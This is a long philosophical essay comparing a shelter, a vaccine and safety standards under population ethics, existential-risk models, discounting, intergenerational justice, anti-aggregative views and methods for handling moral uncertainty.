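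This result strengthens the argument from large numbers, since a funder can no longer dismiss it merely by refusing to add up welfare across lives. Similar results hold for several egalitarian views, and for variable-value views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. But the result doesn't show that the total view is right. If most of the background population consists of advanced aliens whose lives are also worth 1, the critical level is 1, only the shelter's 8,000 in benefits to people now living still counts, and the standards rank higher. If the aliens live better than future humans would, human survival lowers the average. And if wild animals' lives are on average slightly bad, the critical level is slightly negative, so even adding people with slightly bad lives can be an improvement. The average view thus makes the choice between a shelter and a vaccine depend on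 the happiness of creatures we will never meet, which seems a good reason to doubt it.

The proofs do not cover person-affecting views, which Tarsney and Thomas's 2020 preprint lists among the questions for future research. The preprint also notes that the results are not necessarily good news for total utilitarians.

### Bad lives and uncertain futures

Most people who feel no duty to create happy people do feel a duty not to create miserable ones, a pair of beliefs philosophers call the asymmetry. In its simplest form, adding a person with well-being w counts as w if w is negative and as zero otherwise. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, again explains its appeal in terms of complaints. Someone we create with a bad life is our victim, but there is no victim if we don't create someone who would have had a good life.

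The asymmetry, taken strictly, favours extinction. Suppose one future life in ten is bad, with a value of −1, and the rest are good. By helping humanity survive, the shelter adds an expected 10 million bad lives and 90 million good ones, but the good ones count for nothing, so its score is about −10 million.

Thomas finds this unconvincing. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Good lives can't oblige us to create anyone, but they may justify creating a population that also contains some bad lives. On his version, the extra people count as a group. If their average well-being is positive, they add nothing, and if it is negative, they count against the project.

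It is less clear whether good future lives can also justify making existing people worse off. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can have a life worth 10, or a life worth 9 if we also create three happy people. On a "hard" view, we must not make Adam worse off to create them, while on a "soft" view either choice is permissible. A government that taxed its citizens to build the shelter, purely so that later people would exist, would act wrongly on a hard view and permissibly on a soft one.

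So far the outcomes have been known in advance, but a shelter only changes the odds. Thomas therefore proposes three principles for reducing risky choices to certain ones. First, the choice depends, for each person, only on the probability of each pair of well-being levels, one under each option, and not on which coin toss produces the pair. Second, within any one outcome, it doesn't matter which people get which levels. Third, giving every person the same number of copies with the same interests doesn't change the answer.

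He proves that anyone who accepts these principles and has a complete theory for outcomes that are certain also has one for risky outcomes. A total utilitarian must then maximise expected total well-being. Someone who holds the average view must maximise expected total well-being divided by the expected number of people, which generally differs from expected average well-being.

A wide, hard version of the asymmetry uses the same formula, but with expected numbers in place of certain ones. The shelter adds an expected 100 million people with good lives, who count as zero, so its score stays at 8,000. If future lives averaged −0.1, it would score about −10 million. This theory compares only two options at a time. With three or more, the asymmetry can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another, and Thomas suggests breaking such cycles with methods from voting theory. The example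 avoids them by comparing each project with doing nothing, but a funder who compared the projects directly with one another might encounter one.

Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. Suppose the safety standards had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing one future life in a thousand from falling to −1. They would prevent 10 million bad lives in expectation. Even a narrow person-affecting funder who accepts the asymmetry should prefer these standards to the vaccine, although that funder scored the original standards at zero. The case for projects that prevent misery therefore depends less on the choice of population view than the case for projects that only increase happiness or the number of people.

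### Why high risk lowers the value of survival

Every score so far for the shelter's future benefit is based on an assumed 10^14 future people. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but argues that existential risk as high as Ord's one in six would count against, rather than for, the claim that prevention is extremely valuable.

His simplest model has a constant risk r of extinction in every century and a constant value v for each century that humanity survives. The chance of surviving the first century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The future is therefore worth

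v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for those that follow, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives fr × v/r = fv. The r cancels because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a shorter future to protect. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

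With 10 billion lives a century, a constant risk of 20% per century leaves an expected future of 40 billion people. An expected future of 10^14 people would require a constant risk of about 0.01%. At 20%, v/r is 50 billion lives, so the shelter's risk reduction of one in a million is worth 50,000 lives, the same as the vaccine. The value of the standards falls to 4,000 lives. Someone who fully accepts the total view could then have no reason to prefer the shelter to the vaccine.

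Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions make reducing risk more valuable. At a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number. Without growth, cutting risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which no known project could do, is worth five-ninths of v.

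*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in economics. It models a family line that cares about all its descendants and keeps a constant size, and finds that the yearly risk of extinction acts as the family's discount rate, so its distant future counts for less today when that risk is higher.

Risk could also be high now and fall later, which longtermists call the time of perils. The table gives Thorstad's results for reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

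| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk therefore has astronomical value only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of death each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second has almost no hope of survival and would do better to enjoy the time left.

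Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk too weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that even complete political unity would not be enough, because a country with 5% of the world's people would come to care about at most twenty times as many people, and the argument requires a much larger change. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. But in that model consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, which they seldom do for global safety.

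Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered pathogen could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every risk. He says the question is too large for the paper. His analysis therefore omits one of the main ways risk could fall quickly, though a world ruled by one power could become a permanent tyranny.

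### Replies to Thorstad

The most effective reply is that nobody should be certain risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, quotes Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose, for example, that there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% after two centuries. The shelter is then worth about 8 million lives in expectation, 160 times as many as the vaccine saves, and nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance that risk drops.

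The uncertainty has to be about a future fall in risk. If the risk is constant and the shelter removes a fixed fraction of it, the shelter's value is fv at every level of risk, so uncertainty about the level doesn't affect that value.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* also suggests that even a constant risk may be lower than people think. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng believes that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, used in climate economics, is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, the shelter would be worth a million lives. Thorstad can accept this, since he argues against combining very high risk with astronomical value, and anyone who adopts Ng's figure no longer claims that the risk is very high.

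Another forum post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that advanced technology might create immense well-being in a short time, so even a doomed civilisation could achieve a great deal before it ended. This is possible, but it requires very fast growth. If humanity expanded into space in every direction, the value of a century might grow with the cube of the time elapsed. Even then, in Thorstad's model, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only about 60 times the value of the present century. That is large but far short of astronomical, and it is smaller still if the expansion starts late. The post adds that any chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else. Thorstad answers that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space and that nobody has a settled theory of how to make decisions about infinite value.

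Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares far-future projects with near-term ones using two simple models that account for uncertainty about how far ahead we can predict our effects. He concludes that the longtermist projects may have higher expected value, but on some plausible assumptions only because of minuscule chances of enormous payoffs. The shelter can beat the vaccine without relying on chances that small, because even a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries adds about 800,000 lives to its score. The funder still needs evidence that the chance is as high as 1%, and the arguments Thorstad examines provide very little.

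## Testing the ranking for fairness between generations

The scores for the shelter, the vaccine and the safety standards add up benefits regardless of who receives them or who pays. A policy that impoverished everyone alive to make a much larger later generation slightly richer could score very well. It would be unjust under theories of intergenerational equity, which concern what each generation may claim from the others and what it may refuse to give. Page's *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* draws this contrast for energy policy. An analyst can discount the future costs of radioactive waste and depleted oil fields and add them to present costs, or treat them as a question of justice.

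### What a generation may claim

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, John Rawls was the first to make obligations to future people a central part of a systematic theory of justice. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belong to. In 1971 he assumed that they would agree to save for their successors because they care about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and instead required them to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

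Under Rawls's *just savings principle*, a society that cannot yet sustain just institutions must save enough for its successors to have them. Once those institutions are secure, each generation need only preserve them and leave at least the equivalent of what it received. It has no duty to make its descendants as rich as possible. A funder who followed Rawls would therefore give much higher priority to preventing a war or pandemic that could destroy courts and elected governments than to avoiding the loss of some future economic growth.

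Other philosophers say that justice requires leaving people *enough*, often defined as the means to meet their basic needs. People have strong claims when they fall below this threshold, and weaker claims or none above it. If future people would have enough anyway, the small improvement that the safety standards might bring would count for nothing under a strict version of this view. If the standards kept people from hunger, they would rank very high.

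Sufficiency theorists also disagree about what to do when not everyone can have enough. One rule is to maximise the number of people who reach the threshold, which would favour helping a hundred people who are just below it over ten who are starving. A charity that reports only how many people it has lifted above a poverty line in effect follows this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this rule and describes an alternative that gives people more weight the worse off they are.

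Theories of sustainability focus on what one generation passes to the next. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) credits the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss with the principles that each generation should conserve options, quality and access. The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* sets out the theory, in which the Earth is a trust that each generation may use but must look after for the next. Conserving options means keeping the natural and cultural resource base diverse. Conserving quality means leaving the planet in no worse condition. Conserving access means giving all members of the present generation fair use of what they inherited and preserving that use for later generations.

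A generation can preserve the quality of what it passes on while leaving its successors fewer options. If a trustee sells a trust fund's shares in two energy companies and a computer company and puts everything into one oil company, the fund may keep its value but lose its diversification. A calculation of total well-being could fail to reflect a similar loss if a society became richer while relying on a single crop. The principles allow trade-offs, so a generation may use up a mineral if it leaves enough knowledge and capital for its successors to develop a substitute.

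If one generation damages the planet, later ones must repair it, though they can spread the cost over time by issuing bonds. Nobody could repair human extinction or the permanent loss of another species, which is a reason to rank irreversible harms above equally large harms that later people could undo.

Fairness between generations can also concern how freedom is shared. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, cites a German Constitutional Court decision that overturned the government's climate bill because it left too much of the emissions reduction to the future, when people would have to give up more of their freedom. Schmidt assumes that respect for future people requires securing enough freedom for each of them, but that this respect alone gives no reason to bring free people into existence.

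Most theories of equity are limited in the same way because, as Schmidt and Barrett point out, it is hard to say whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came to exist. Someone who ranks risks by these theories would count the harm extinction would do to people now alive, but not the loss of trillions of possible lives. They would worry more than a total utilitarian about a collapse that leaves many generations of survivors in misery, because those survivors would have claims against us.

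### Discounting

Economists usually compare present and future benefits with a formula that grew out of Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the yearly rate at which an analyst discounts future consumption, δ (delta) is pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The remaining term, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. It also expresses aversion to inequality, since a high η gives much more weight to a dollar for a poor person than for a rich one.

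With no pure time preference, an η of 1 and growth of 2% a year, r is 2%, and a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today. Adding 1% of pure time preference lowers this to about $5. If a catastrophe made later generations poorer than we are, g would be negative, and η × g would be a reason to spend more on them.

The growth term applies to money, not to lives. A rich person gains less than a poor one from an extra dollar, but that doesn't make the rich person's death less bad. When an analyst compares deaths at different dates, only δ matters, and a life t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + δ)^t.

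| Pure time preference per year | Weight of a life in 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years | Whole future counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 0.37 | 1/145 | 1/21,000 | 100 years |
| 3% | 1/19 | 1/2.6 million | 1/6.9 trillion | 33 years |

The last column adds up the weights of all future years, assuming a constant population. At 1%, the million-year future behind the restricted estimate counts for 10 billion lives instead of 10^14, and the shelter's future benefit falls from 100 million lives to 10,000. Adding the 8,000 living people it saves in expectation brings its total to 18,000, well below the vaccine's 50,000. The two projects rank equally at a rate of about 0.24% a year, so a small disagreement about δ can reverse the ranking.

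Ramsey thought that giving less weight to later enjoyments had no ethical defence and came from a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick, Rawls and Parfit also rejected this kind of discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, someone in 1526 could have treated the deaths of 2.6 million people today as no worse than the death of one neighbour. Few of us would accept that our lives were worth so little merely because we were born later.

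One argument for a positive discount rate is that people may care more about those close to them, and later generations are usually more distant from us. This is a reasonable defence of some partiality, but not of a constant rate. We may care more about our children than our great-grandchildren, but we are hardly closer to people living 10,000 years from now than to those living 10,100 years from now. Schmidt notes that longtermism is compatible with a discount rate that falls over time in this way.

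The impatience citizens show when they save and borrow gives them no authority to discount somebody else's life, though some economists argue that governments should respect that impatience. A person who borrows for a holiday is deciding between their own present and future.

A third argument is that a discount rate of zero may be wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks 0% and 3% are equally likely to be the right rate. If she averages the weights the two rates imply, a life 500 years away counts about half as much as a life today, as it would at a rate of 0.14%. Moral doubt about discounting therefore reduces the value of the distant future much less than a firm belief in 3% does.

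### The problem with an endless future

A zero rate treats all generations equally, but this causes a problem if the future has no end. Suppose good lives, worth 1, alternate with bad ones, worth 0, in an endless series of generations. Raising the second generation from 0 to 1 seems a clear improvement, because one generation gains and nobody loses. But both the original series and the new one contain endlessly many good and bad generations, so we could produce the second by rearranging the first. If the order of generations makes no difference, the two series must be equally good, which contradicts the judgment that the second is better.

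A weaker version of equal treatment avoids the contradiction by requiring indifference only when a finite number of generations change places. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking can satisfy even this version, reward every improvement and be continuous, meaning that very small changes in well-being never change the ranking abruptly. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and proved that no formula for scoring endless futures can both treat generations equally in this weaker sense and reward every improvement.

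The usual formulas illustrate the conflict. The total is infinite before and after the second generation's gain. The long-run average doesn't change when a single generation gains. A discounted total does rise, because it gives every generation a positive weight, but the weights shrink with time, so it treats generations unequally. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both conditions exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can explicitly construct one.

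A funder can avoid the problem by assuming that humanity faces a constant chance of extinction each year. However small that chance is, the expected total is then finite. Another option is to accept an incomplete ranking, in which one future is better than another if its running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead. Some pairs of futures then can't be ranked because the lead keeps changing. Longtermists' estimates of future lives, such as 10^14 or 10^24, are finite, so these proofs do not refute them. But the proofs are a reason to distrust any argument that a project must come first because its benefits might be infinite.

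### How much the present can owe

Without discounting, even a finite future can require extreme sacrifices today. Suppose all eight billion people alive gave up 90% of their well-being, a loss equal to 7.2 billion good lives. A gain of 0.0072% for each of 10^14 future people would make up for it. The total view therefore implies that we should accept near-ruin to make each later life better by less than one part in ten thousand. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow have used this kind of result to argue for a positive discount rate.

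According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving priority to the worse off could also require large sacrifices for minuscule benefits, unless future people would be better off than we are anyway. A sufficiency threshold sets a clearer limit. Later people cannot reasonably demand that we fall below a decent standard of living to give them a trivial improvement.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a cap on the sacrifice morality can require, society today is nowhere near it. This is persuasive for rich countries, which could spend far more on preventing pandemics without giving up anything important. Schmidt and Barrett add that demands on institutions are less troubling than demands on individuals, and that institutions can reduce the total burden by dividing the work. But institutions get their money from people, so somebody still has to check what a policy costs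 the poorest taxpayers. Knowing that we are far below a cap also doesn't show us where it is. Someone who accepts the total view needs a separate moral principle to explain why the sacrifices should ever stop.

### Refusing to add up small claims

Some philosophers object to adding up small benefits to different people, as all these calculations do. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a runaway train that will kill a man on the track unless a bystander stops it. Stopping it would make every passenger somewhat late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. No passenger suffers the combined inconvenience, so none has a complaint as strong as his.

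Curran then imagines Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay for a treatment that will save ten patients from certain death. He could instead fund AI safety research in a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve the risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient would gain almost certain survival, while each citizen's chance of survival would rise by only one in two million. On views that compare people's claims one by one, Arthur must help the patients.

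Less strict views let Arthur add up claims of comparable strength, so he could weigh ten people's combined claims to avoid paralysis against one person's claim to avoid death. Curran argues that tiny risks of death are not comparable with near-certain death. If a child is choking across the road, a passer-by must help even though crossing carries a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Someone who must accept such a risk to save another person can't use it as a competing claim.

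Arthur might look at outcomes instead of chances and say that 50 people will die if he doesn't fund the research. Curran replies that this would be reasonable if each citizen faced a separate risk, because then about 50 people would die. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so if Arthur funds the research, he will almost certainly let ten patients die and save nobody.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing cash for about a thousand very poor households with funding for AI research that has a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen adds that coming into existence, if it is a benefit at all, is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Each of the many people who might benefit from preventing extinction would then have a weak claim, because the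 benefit would be both moderate and very unlikely.

These objections depend on how much a project reduces the risk. Curran says the claims are weak mainly because we can change the far future only slightly, whether the original danger is large or small. A treaty that cut the risk of a deadly war by one percentage point would give every living person a claim about 20,000 times as strong as each citizen's claim on Arthur. Under these views, a decision by a government or an AI company could rank high even though a small donation to the same cause would not.

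The vaccine needs the same check. If it would save 50,000 known patients who are about to die, each of them has a very strong claim. If it would protect 50 million people from a one-in-a-thousand risk, it would save the same number of lives, but each person's claim is much weaker. Each claim is still a thousand times as strong as a living person's claim to the shelter, which lowers that person's risk of death by one in a million.

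Curran acknowledges that refusing to add up small claims would count against many ordinary measures to prevent natural disasters, because each resident gains so little. She thinks a plausible moral theory should require us to save the man on the track and also permit such measures, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue openly against views that rule out adding up small claims, because hardly any real longtermist project would satisfy them.

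### What the living lose from extinction

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this test in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She concludes that extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, including pain, early death and the distress of knowing that humanity is about to end. These reasons would not apply if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. People who never exist can't reject anything, so neither their missing happiness nor the loss of civilisation as such makes extinction wrong.

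Samuel Scheffler sees a greater loss for the living. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects many people to lose interest in projects such as cancer research, because much of what we value depends on others coming after us. He makes a similar argument about a world where everyone has become infertile. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that we love humanity and want it to survive and flourish.

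Both accounts justify spending money to prevent extinction, but not unlimited amounts, because the distress and loss of purpose they describe would be about the same whether humanity could have had a trillion descendants or 10^24. Scheffler's account also covers a slow decline in births, which might wrong nobody on Finneron-Burns's account.

### Whether very high stakes outweigh other duties

Greaves and MacAskill answer many of these objections with the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise is that we ought to choose one of the best options when a huge amount of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They then claim that the most important decisions facing us today, such as where to give money, meet all three conditions. They conclude that we ought to choose options that are close to best, which by their earlier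 argument means close to best for the far future.

The first premise is fairly modest. It allows that torture is always wrong, and Greaves and MacAskill deny that the French Revolution's good long-term effects, if it had any, could justify the guillotine. Most people also accept that war can override ordinary freedoms, such as buying luxuries. The second premise is more open to question. Greaves and MacAskill base the high stakes on their main and low estimates of the future population, but on the restricted estimate, bednets beat two of their three longtermist examples.

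Greaves and MacAskill also reply to the objection about adding small claims. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other person's prospects, and neither does someone who votes or reduces their carbon emissions. Yet people sometimes have a duty to do these things, and the natural explanation is that the small effects add up. But in a footnote they concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Arthur's choice does involve this, and a health ministry's decision to move money from hospitals to research on extinction may too.

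Heikkinen objects that how the stakes are divided also matters. We may plausibly lie to save ten lives, because each of the ten has more to lose than the person who hears the lie. But preventing an astronomical number of broken fingernails could also have enormous total value, and letting someone die for that seems wrong. In *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen also rejects the principle, partly by appeal to the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would undermine our duty to fight climate change, since climate policy also affects who will be born.

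Charlotte Unruh goes further and denies that we have a general duty to make things go best. On her view, we must help others often enough but have some freedom to choose whom. The forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the case of a drowning person whom anyone could save by pressing a button. Refusing to press it out of a preference for supporting music would be indecent. If a second button supported the arts and only one button could work, some people might think either choice permissible, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide.

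The post makes a good case against ignoring large benefits that cost us nothing. Most disputes about priorities are harder because the money could be spent on something else. The stakes-sensitivity argument is strongest when a donor is choosing between extinction research and a luxury or an opera house, and much weaker when the alternative is saving identifiable people who will otherwise die.

### Who pays and who caused the risk

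Whether a project is fair can depend on where its money comes from. If a bednet programme saves one life for every $4,000, taking $1 billion from it would lead to about 250,000 deaths, mostly of young children in Africa. Raising the same sum from a tax on private jets might cause none. A ranking that lists only the benefits of each project does not show this difference.

Schmidt and Barrett ask why we should worry about possible people in the far future when there is so much injustice now. They suggest several reasons why the two concerns may conflict less than they seem to. Pandemics fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing them also serves present justice. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction pass the cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if only present people count. That argument supports paying for these measures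 out of rich countries' general budgets, but it doesn't show that they are the best use of money set aside for the poor.

The United Nations University page says that people alive today also have a right to use the planet's resources. It treats relieving poverty as part of protecting the environment, because poor people need the desire and the ability to conserve. It acknowledges that these aims sometimes conflict. For instance, a poor country that gave up cheap coal to reduce the risk of climate disaster would pay heavily to help solve a problem that others mostly caused. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution, while Africa has produced about 3%.

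Those who cause a risk have a separate reason to pay for reducing it. States with nuclear weapons and companies that build advanced AI impose risks on people who have no say and may receive few of the benefits. If a foundation lists AI safety as a cause for donors, the ranking may lead charities to pay for precautions that the companies should fund. The foundation could still decide to act because the companies won't, but it should say that it is paying for something the companies owe. Nobody caused the risk from asteroids, so who pays to find them should depend mainly on who can afford it.

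Compensation for past injustice has a similar status. Schmidt and Barrett note that justice may require the wrongdoer specifically to compensate the victim. A government that owes money to people whose land it took can't cancel the debt by spending the money on a shelter. An emergency might justify paying late, but the government would still owe the money, and a danger that lasts for centuries can't justify delaying payment for that long.

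### Questions to put to a ranking

- What rate of pure time preference does the ranking use, and does the order change at 0%, 0.1% or 1%?
- Does the project protect people from falling below a decent standard of living, or does it add to the well-being of people who will already have enough?
- Which options, natural resources and institutions would later generations lose, and could they restore them?
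- How much would the project improve the prospects of the person it helps most, and who has the strongest claim against it?
- Would the project still be worth its cost if only people now alive counted?
- What would the money otherwise pay for, and how poor are the people who would go without?
- Who created the risk or profits from it, and are they paying their share?
- What is the most that the ranking could require the present generation to give up, and what principle sets that limit?

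## Choosing priorities when moral views disagree

A funder who recalculates a ranking under several moral views may get a different ranking under each. Philosophers have proposed various methods for turning conflicting rankings into a single decision, and the funder's choice of project can depend on the method used, even if their beliefs stay the same.

Suppose the funder choosing between the shelter, the vaccine and the safety standards has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 20% in the total view, 40% in the narrow person-affecting view and 40% in the wide one. The shelter scored 100 million good lives on the total view but 8,000 on the other two. The vaccine scored 50,000 on all three, and the standards scored 10 million on the total and wide views but zero on the narrow one. A different option scores highest on each view, and the vaccine scores higher than the shelter on both person-affecting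 views. The percentages could also be the shares of a committee that hold each view, since Greaves and Ord note that their approach could be applied to disagreement within a group.

### Following the most credible view

The simplest method is to act on whichever view the funder finds most credible. Two views tie here at 40%, so the method allows either the vaccine or the standards. The tie also depends on how she counts views. If she treats the hard and soft versions of the wide view as separate theories with 20% each, the narrow view becomes the most credible and the method selects the vaccine, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Greaves and Ord doubt that there is any privileged way to count theories.

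They also object that a funder who has only 10% credence in her favourite theory could choose a project she is 90% sure is much worse than another. She would also have no reason to find out what the other theories recommend, even if she found them almost as credible.

### Weighing views by what is at stake

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The funder multiplies a project's score on each view by her credence in that view, then adds up the results to get the project's expected choice-worthiness.

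- Shelter: 0.2 × 100 million + 0.8 × 8,000 ≈ 20 million
- Vaccine: 50,000 on every view, so 50,000
- Standards: 0.2 × 10 million + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 million = 6 million

The shelter ranks well above the vaccine overall, even though the funder has 80% credence in views that rank it lower. Greaves and Ord defend this kind of result by comparing it to locking a bicycle. Theft on any given day is unlikely, but losing the bicycle would be far worse than the inconvenience of locking it.

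On these figures, a credence of about one in 2,400 in the total view is enough to rank the shelter above the vaccine. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people a century. Everyone now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves 700 million in expectation. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the total view determines the choice if the funder's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

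The ratio grows with the number of future people because the stakes grow without limit on the total view but not on most rival views. With 10^24 future people instead of 10^14, a credence of one in 24 trillion in the total view would be enough to rank the shelter above the vaccine.

The wide view is harder to override because it also counts the well-being of future people. The standards' score on that view grows in proportion to the future population, just as the shelter's does on the total view. If the funder splits the rest of her credence evenly between the person-affecting views, she needs a credence of just over 5% in the total view for the shelter to beat the standards, whether the future population is 10^14 or 10^24. Greaves and Ord's proof covers person-affecting views that give no weight to future people, or that count only those who will exist whatever we do. A funder who wants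 to limit the total view's influence can therefore look for rival views that give weight to the distant future for other reasons.

The effect of large numbers also applies to critical-level views. Greaves and Ord show that a 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 0.5 is equivalent to 50% in a single view with a critical level of 0.1. Expected choice-worthiness also implies something close to the repugnant conclusion. A large enough population living barely above the averaged critical level will outrank any smaller population of very happy people. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the method because of such results.

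### Comparing units across theories

These sums assume that one good life is worth the same on every view. This is fairly natural for the total and person-affecting views, which place the same value on helping an existing person and differ only on who else counts. Other pairs of views have less in common. Greaves and Ord compare four people whose well-being averages 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller group is better by 25 points on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. A funder who gave the two views equal credence would choose the larger group. But the average view only ranks outcomes and compares the gaps between them, so multiplying all its scores by a million would leave the view unchanged and lead her to choose the smaller group.

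The choice of unit can also determine which of the three projects ranks highest. If each point on the person-affecting views were worth five points on the total view, the standards would score 22 million and the shelter about 20 million.

Holden Karnofsky faced a similar problem when deciding how to divide the money of Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) describes two views about animals. In one, a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and in the other it doesn't matter at all. If the unit is one improved human life and both views are equally likely, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens does more good than helping 1,000 people. If the unit is one improved chicken life, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second.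 The average is then astronomical too, so helping humans always takes priority. Karnofsky finds the human unit more intuitive but has no clear principle for choosing it.

Normalising the views before weighing them is one way to give each equal influence. One version sets every view's best option at 1 and its worst at 0, which gives the standards a score of 0.42, the vaccine 0.40 and the shelter 0.26. Another version divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, and puts the vaccine narrowly ahead of the standards. If the funder adds "do nothing" to the list of options, the second version puts the standards ahead, even though nobody favours that option. Greaves and Ord mention this dependence on the list as a weakness. A funder could avoid it by normalising over all possible options, but it is hard to say what those are.

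The shelter comes last under both versions, so the choice of unit matters. Greaves and Ord agree that it is an open question whether the total view would dominate real decisions when scores are normalised.

Credences also need to stay fixed while the funder compares projects. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that when credences shift with context, some methods can reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose one theory scores project A at 10 and project B at 11, while another scores them at 1 and 2. Both prefer B. A funder who scores A by the first theory and B by the second would compare 10 with 2 and choose A. Someone who judges shelters as a longtermist and vaccines as a doctor runs the same risk.

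### Voting and bargaining

Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person unsure about morality could imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. In a parliament of 100 seats, the total view would have 20 delegates and each of the two person-affecting views would have 40.

If delegates voted on two projects at a time, no project would beat both of the others. The shelter beats the standards by 60 votes to 40, the standards beat the vaccine by 60 to 40, and the vaccine beats the shelter by 80 to 20. Whoever chose the order of the votes could therefore choose the winner. Ranked-choice voting would eliminate the shelter, which has the fewest first preferences. Its 20 supporters prefer the standards to the vaccine, so the standards would win. If delegates instead approved their top two projects, the vaccine would win with 80 approvals, against 60 for each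 of the others.

Delegates who can bargain have a reason to change the projects. Suppose the shelter's builders could equip it to make vaccines in ordinary years, which would weaken its protection by a tenth but save 45,000 people now alive. The new shelter would be worth about 90 million on the total view and 52,200 on the narrow view, where it would beat the original vaccine. Sixty delegates would then rank it first. Expected choice-worthiness would still favour the original shelter, by about 20 million to 18 million, because the gain to living people is small compared with the loss to future ones.

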